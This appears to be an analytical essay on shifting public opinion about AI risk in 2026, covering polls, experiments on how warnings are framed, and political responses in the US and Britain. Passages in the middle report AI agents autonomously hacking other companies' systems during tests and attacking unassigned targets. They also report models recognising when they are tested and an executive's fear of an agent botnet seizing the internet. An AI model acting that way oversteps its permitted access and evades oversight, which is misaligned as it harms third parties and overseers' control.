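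In the same poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The better-informed group, by their own account, were also more likely to be very excited about it (12 percent, compared with 3 percent). People who feel well informed about AI seem to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative.

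However, feeling well informed about AI is a poor guide to knowledge of it. In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 Americans to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of the whole sample. Yet daily users judged 49 percent of the statements correctly and the whole sample 48 percent, about the same as guessing. If fear of AI comes from ignorance, daily use therefore does little to reduce it.

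Daily users were also about as likely as respondents overall to describe themselves as worried about AI (48 percent, compared with half). The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in late 2024 to 72 percent, while the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19 to 30 percent. The online sample was not randomly chosen, so these levels are less certain than Pew's.

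### Why users seem calmer in a single survey

Other surveys do find users more favourable. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), users had overwhelmingly positive opinions of generative AI and most non-users had negative ones, though only 6.5 percent of participants were non-users. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that the most frequent users thought highly of the technology, but they were a small group, and 49 percent of the country expected AI to affect the world badly.

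That does not show that using AI calmed these people, because they chose to use it, just as science fiction fans choose what they watch. People who try AI and dislike it may also stop using it, and a later survey would then count them as non-users.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) uses British surveys of more than 4,000 adults each in 2023 and 2024 to examine whether differences in AI use between men and women go with differences in how risky they think AI is for society. The surveys questioned different people each year, so they cannot show whether an individual's worry came before the decision to avoid AI. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues found that women, who trailed men in chatbot use by 11 points in 2024, have now caught up. But the gap in attitudes remains, with 43 percent of women and 36 percent of men expecting AI to have a negative effect on society.

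In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania sorted Americans by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it at most a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day. The results are for June and July.

| Expected AI to have a negative effect over ten years on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
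|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic about the country and education, but no less worried than other people about jobs or privacy. If using AI were generally reassuring, it should have eased those worries too. Someone who uses a chatbot to learn Spanish finds out that it can teach, but not whether her employer plans to replace her or whether anyone could switch off a far more capable system.

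Annenberg also surveyed the same 1,241 people twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed overall, from 42 to 40 percent, but it rose from 46 to 54 percent among non-users and fell from 34 to 29 percent among heavy users.

That could have happened without anyone changing their mind. Annenberg grouped people into users and non-users anew in each survey, and the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. If some pessimistic users stopped using AI, the non-users would have become more pessimistic on average and the remaining users more optimistic. The shift could also be due to chance, because there were only 195 non-users in the spring and 253 in the summer. Annenberg reports how individuals' answers changed across the whole panel, but not separately for people who had started using AI.

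A much smaller panel comes closer to supporting the idea that use calms people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year, and they reported growing dependence on AI over that time. On a scale from 1 to 5, their negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. Their positive attitudes also fell, from 3.84 to 3.65, so they seem to have become more indifferent to AI, not fonder of it. A change in the average of so few people cannot show that use caused it. A better test would be to give chatbots to a random half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves' fears a year later.

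### From Mythos to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. They were meant to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. At that point, the company was mainly worried about people misusing the model.

By June, Dario Amodei was also warning about the models themselves. He wrote that "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow Mythos, and that laws that only required companies to be transparent were not enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

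On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI says AI model autonomously hacked rival's systems during internal test* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion the week before. Both companies believed it might be the first publicly disclosed case of an AI model breaking into another company's systems on its own during a controlled test.

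Sam Altman called an OpenAI model's hacking of a startup a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models". News readers saw the more familiar story of a rogue AI in headlines such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Anyone whose fear grew that week may have been responding to the hacking, to the word "rogue" or to both.

Anthropic made similar disclosures. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Anthropic's Claude models entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in July, and that the company revealed another case shortly before mid-September.

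Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many of them spoke more calmly to the press than in private. He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

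The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he feared it would as the pressure grew. He also said that some things that had once seemed like science fiction, such as models recognising that they were being tested, had become routine in his work.

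Familiarity with AI did not calm Coxon, just as it had not calmed Hinton and Bengio. But many of his colleagues worked with the same models and stayed.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for failures in its alignment methods, stayed but publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about what might follow once AI systems began to improve themselves. So his view is consistent with the experience of someone who uses Claude every day and finds it harmless.

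Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams about two weeks earlier, published his reasons on September 11. He wrote that many safety researchers felt that their companies were trapped in a race they could not safely continue, and that leaving it would not help.

The next day, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which might outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that, in the OpenAI incident, a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,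 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He was not asking companies to stop training models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he thought that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three parts:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once, with desks, badges and laptops.
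2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards. The US government might have to exempt them from competition law, which restricts such agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies do not speed up while American ones slow down. It might include a "speed limit" on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

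Altman and Elon Musk both said they agreed, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. Within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, the chief executives of three competing companies had asked for a slower pace.

### Did opinion move?

Ipsos has polled Americans for Reuters since March 2026 on what effect AI is having on society. In August, 36 percent said it was negative. The share was 39 percent, the highest so far, in a poll that ended on September 20, eight days after Amodei's essay, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

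That rise could easily be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll was about as large, the margin on the difference between them is about 4 points. A lack of awareness can't explain why the rise was so small, because 69 percent of people said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. But the August poll came after OpenAI's disclosure, so comparing the two polls can show only the effect of September's events.

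Reuters/Ipsos also asked a question closer to the fear of losing control, once before the July and September news and once after both. In early October 2026, 62 percent of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that roughly the same share of voters had said so in August 2025. Among all adults, the August 2025 figure was 58 percent, according to GovTech. The apparent four-point rise from that figure to October's 62 percent comes mostly or entirely from leaving out people who are not registered to vote.

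In May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation (reported in The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023)). Its wording was different, so the comparison is rough. But the share of people who think AI could bring disaster does not seem to have changed much after three years of growing use and a summer in which AI agents escaped.

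The word "could" may partly explain the stability. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 2 percent in 2025 and puts it at 20 percent now would answer yes both times. Two polls 14 months apart could also miss a fall and recovery like the one in YouGov's figures on extinction.

Polls on the pace of AI show no surge either. About two-thirds of Americans told Pew in February that AI was advancing too fast. In October, 64 percent gave a similar answer to the polling centre AP-NORC, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Annenberg's panel covers the release of Mythos, but its second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

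### Jobs, bills and distrust of companies

Sceptics about loss of control think attitudes to AI soured in 2026 mostly for more ordinary reasons. The timing supports them, because Quinnipiac found the 11-point rise in the share expecting harm in their daily lives by March, before OpenAI's agents had hacked anyone. The clearest change in Annenberg's panel was in opposition to building data centres nearby, which rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. The rise was just as large when Annenberg compared each person's two answers. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, 72 percent named electricity costs and 64 percent water use.

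Worries about job losses and about how companies use AI also grew. In Gallup's series, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026, while the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent. Among adults under 30, whose general opinion of AI worsened most, the share expecting job losses rose 13 points and the share trusting businesses fell 10.

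Reuters and Ipsos found in June that 53 percent of Americans feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. According to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, graduates were much more likely than other people to use AI regularly, but about as likely to have this fear. By October, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for foreign competition and 73 percent for large corporations.

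These figures explain the cooling of early 2026 better than the agents' escape does, but not completely. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell by nine points, while the share expecting fewer jobs fell by only two. Trust in business followed general opinion more closely, but it was higher in 2026 than in 2023, even though about as many people thought AI did more harm than good in both years.

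Fear of losing control was also common before any of this. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found in August 2025 that 67 percent of respondents expected AI to have consequences that people would be unable to control, almost as many as the 71 percent who were concerned about permanent job losses. The two worries may have the same source, because an agent that can work unsupervised for a week can replace an employee but can also do damage for a week before anyone notices. If people have understood this, growing fear about jobs is consistent with the idea that attitudes follow AI's capabilities.

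Party politics also affects how people see AI. The Rutgers researchers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Differences in use cannot explain the reversal, because Pew found that almost equal shares of both parties use chatbots. The change followed the election of a president who strongly supports AI companies.

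Everyday use may even create a new fear. In the October Ipsos poll described by The Pulse of NH, 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. The figure was 67 percent among people under 50, who use chatbots most.

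## Does the way a warning is framed decide whether it is heard?

In September 2026 most Americans followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, yet their opinion of AI hardly changed. The danger a warning describes may affect whether people listen. Critics have long said that warnings of extinction do harm by drawing attention away from other dangers.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

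In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people judge such risks in public, reports that *The Washington Post* soon quoted critics who thought people worried about AI were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that exaggerated, apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

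The complaint may be about readers, who might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction. It may also be about newspapers, funders and parliaments, which have limited space, money and time.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about readers. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening sentence or two, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

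Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both the first and the third experiment. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual threshold should produce three or four false positives, so they adjusted their results for this.

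One result suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the significance threshold after the adjustment. But the same people rated the harms as slightly more likely, and neither difference reappeared in the third experiment. The third experiment is stronger evidence because it had 4,800 participants and each rated every outcome, while participants in the second rated only one outcome of each kind.

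In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room to rate human extinction as worse than other very bad outcomes.

The participants were paid volunteers who answered just after reading, so the experiments cannot show what they thought a week later. A rating scale also lets people add a new worry without giving up an old one, which an institution often can't do. A parliamentary committee that spends six of its ten days of AI hearings on extinction has four left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore accepts the result as evidence about individuals but considers the question open for research funding and regulators' attention.

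*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also looked at institutions, including whether talk of extinction leads politicians to legislate for the future instead of the present. It found this claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. This evidence is not conclusive, because ChatGPT increased attention to every AI issue at once, and attention to bias might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

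The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as settling the matter. "Complements" in the title is the economic term for goods that people buy together, such as bread and butter. The post also objects to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" in announcing the results, but fairly concludes that a researcher who talks that way was unlikely to be biased towards this finding.

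### Which warnings move people to act?

Talk of extinction may do little to win support for reducing that risk, even if it does no harm to other causes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They are campaigners who believe the extinction risk is real, but they complain that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

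Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they may dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films supply some images of one, but Trippenbach and colleagues think these make the danger seem like something for superheroes to deal with.

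An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person had to pick the most and the least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then, some way behind, weapons of mass destruction. Mental health and inequality did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. A single unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score for mental health, so a theme's score can depend a lot on the wording of one sentence.

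The test compared messages with one another, so it can't show how many people any of them would persuade. It also measured what people said would persuade them, not what they did. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a difficulty for a campaign that relies on fear of unemployment to create demand for new laws.

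Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and made many Americans pay attention to nuclear war. They answer that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, abstract dangers become easier to campaign on once something similar has happened. OpenAI's agents provided a partial example nine months after the test, so the low score for existential risk may be out of date.

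Another difficulty is that warning people about one danger may not reduce a different one. A campaign about children might persuade a legislature to require age checks on chatbots. The law may be good, but it would do nothing about an agent that escapes from a company's test environment, because age checks only restrict who uses a chatbot. A campaign about jobs might win retraining grants, which would not address that danger either. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a public that cares about AI to demand wider controls as well. It might, but their test did not measure this.

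*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that the argument about extinction can persuade people who have time to hear it. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar rose from 50 to 70 percent.

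The rise was smaller than it looks. People chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range from "40–60%", but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

| Earlier knowledge of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
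| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as expected, since the others had already heard the case. This fits Field's experiment, in which a few pages of text hardly changed experts' opinions. The expert row reflects only two people who lowered their estimates, too few to show much.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he hopes for, even anonymously. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Still, newcomers who disliked the argument could have lowered their estimates, and none did.

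These results are compatible with those of Trippenbach and colleagues. An hour of argument can raise a willing listener's estimate of the danger, even if a single sentence about it on a screen is less effective than one about jobs. A campaign can buy many short messages, but it can't get most voters to attend an hour-long lecture.

### Security and the race with China

Governments more often justify AI policy by rivalry with China than by extinction. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested how such messages affect the public. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults and told all of them that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article, in one of three versions:

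- A White House security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed for AI that would serve all people.

Everyone then said whether America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so someone who wanted more investment in military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

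The nationalist article and Hawking's appeal changed neither answer. Only the Musk article had an effect, reducing support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe call the reduction slight in their summary but put it at 27 percent in the body of their report, so its size is hard to judge. It is also unclear why the Musk article had an effect when Hawking's appeal did not, because the two differed in both speaker and argument.

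The experiment does not test Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that talk of a race is itself dangerous, because even people who saw no article had just read that a race was starting. To test the claim, researchers would have to give some people the same facts without calling the situation a race. The nationalist article may also have failed because everyone had already heard its main point.

The 2025 test by Trippenbach and colleagues also covered messages about another security theme, weapons of mass destruction, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner who wanted controls on AI could therefore use them to reach people who would ignore a warning about inequality, which appealed most to those aged 25 to 34. But a warning about weapons is a reason to keep AI away from terrorists and foreign enemies, not a reason to worry about a system that an American company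 builds and then can't control.

### Worried, but about other things first

People can agree with a warning without ranking the issue among their main concerns. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters told YouGov that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", according to the Harvard study. In *The Argument*'s poll three years later, 27 percent of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues.

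Jain also reports that 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, about one in 17 ranked AI as a top issue. Given rounding, these shares are practically the same, so expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether people treated AI as a political issue.

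Some of these voters may not have meant their answer very seriously. Others may have thought that no politician could do anything about the danger. Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. He compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but did not show how badly Republicans would suffer once it did. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make AI important to voters.

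The poll ended in early June, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, so the 6 percent figure may have risen since. Pew's ranking before the midterm elections put AI eleventh of 16 issues, which suggests it was still far from a top concern. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when few voters rank an issue highly, companies and officials have more say over what happens.

The September polls do not show that this had changed. Quinnipiac found that 91 percent of Americans called it important to set guardrails for AI, 74 percent of them very important, but it did not ask them to rank guardrails against anything else.

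### Who gives the warning

Most of the best-known warnings in September came from people who run AI companies, and most Americans do not trust them. In the same Quinnipiac University poll, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in these leaders, 29 percent had not much, and 3 percent had a lot.

The distrust was not new. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation surveyed people in five countries. Of those surveyed, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans had the most confidence in university researchers (50 percent) and the US military (49 percent) to develop AI in the public's interest.

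Many Americans distrust AI company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman but support what those leaders ask for. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. At least 60 percent must therefore hold both views. On a separate question about the pace of development, 30 percent of the same respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred a slowdown.

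This makes sense if people are judging the companies more than the warning. Someone who hears an executive say that his product could kill everyone may conclude that he is advertising. She may still want his company inspected, even if she doesn't believe what he says about extinction. Distrust may increase support for standards, as long as someone independent sets them. Quinnipiac did not tell people that some executives also wanted outside checks, so the poll cannot show whether their endorsement raises or lowers support for such checks.

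### How governments took up the warning

Politicians had talked about loss of control before 2026. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023), then British prime minister, listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, and only then "the most unlikely but extreme cases" in which humanity lost control of AI. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. In the autumn of 2026, three official documents gave the subject much more prominence, each describing it in different terms.

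| Document | How it presents the danger | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 23 | Loss of control, blamed on "oligarchs" | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Prison and closure of companies, if Congress passes it |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | A matter of customers' and the public's trust | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards | Voluntary |
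| Andy Burnham's evidence to Parliament, November 30 | Loss of control, through AI that improves itself | An international agreement on four guardrails | None until countries agree |

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders' office, treats loss of control and corporate greed as a single problem, saying the bill will stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". It also quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another and reminds AI companies of their promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous.

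The bill would create a federal department to approve advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill thus also uses the military frame, and it lists export controls among the ways to stop superintelligence abroad.

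The bill's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The definition in the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. By some readings, that would have included models already on sale. The version in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* applies to AI that exceeds people across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

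Sanders blamed the companies, which gave people who distrust them a reason to care about superintelligence. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that there are many such people. But "oligarchs" is a word typical of the left, and it may put off conservatives who share his fear of superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It also reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill. These employees are harder to accuse of marketing than their chief executives are. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thought that an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the present course.

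President Trump rejected restraint the day before Sanders unveiled the bill. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations, in a speech reported by Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake.

A week later he signed an accord on safety with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text says that every company is responsible for developing its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". It has four layers:

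1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release. Its controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

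The part about break-ins is plainly a response to the summer's incidents. So Trump, who opposed restraint, signed a document about alignment and unauthorised hacking whose main commitments do not mention extinction. Presenting safety as good business made it easier for him to sign. At the signing he returned to rivalry with China and said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins."

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord has no legal force, though its steps might one day become law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended but did not sign. A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation, but only if customers found out.

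The new name may also weaken the warning. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that Trump broadened "superintelligence" to include today's AI. If this usage spreads, a voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think he wants to ban the program she uses to draft letters.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham used the fear of losing control more directly. On November 30 he told a committee of members of Parliament that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states his principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should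 be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from criminals.

Burnham cited an attack that had already happened as well as distant dangers. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports his disclosure that attackers had used AI tools to disrupt the department that pays British benefits and pensions. Trippenbach and colleagues would probably approve of the example, since millions of people depend on that department. But the authorities had not yet determined who was behind the cyberattack, and the use of AI tools does not in itself show that an AI system has escaped human control.

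Rival states could all accept Burnham's principle, because each would lose if nobody controlled AI. Nathan Sears's history of earlier threats gives this some support. But states could accept the principle while meaning different things by control. One government might mean that a person approves every important action, and another might mean an off switch in a locked room. The G20 would sign the agreement in November 2027 at the earliest, after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a huge attack by AI agents.

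Official names were a poor guide to this. Burnham's warning came from the institute that Britain had renamed the year before to include "security". Its American counterpart, now renamed again to include "super intelligence", has about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### Will the warning become partisan?

Americans' views on global warming show how a warning can divide people along party lines. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Ten years later Democrats were far more likely to say so, after politicians and commentators on the two sides had taken opposite positions. Many voters have no time to study a technical subject and rely on people they trust.

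There are signs that AI could go the same way. By 2026, Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans, and the parties had swapped positions on whether they trusted it to serve the public. Casar and Sanders want Democrats to make their bill a priority if they win Congress. Trump made AI safety about himself in September, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

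Opinion on the remedies was much less divided. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 9 percent of Americans opposed independent standards. If Republicans make up about three in ten adults, at most about three in ten Republicans were opposed, even if every opponent was a Republican. The accord may help prevent a wider split, because Republicans can now support outside audits as Trump's idea instead of Sanders's. Trippenbach and colleagues also think both parties care about children's safety, although a law to protect children might not address loss of control.

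British politics has so far avoided the split. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, warned about losing control of AI in 2023, and Burnham, from the Labour Party, gave the same warning much more urgently three years later. Neither combined the warning with an attack on the other party's supporters.
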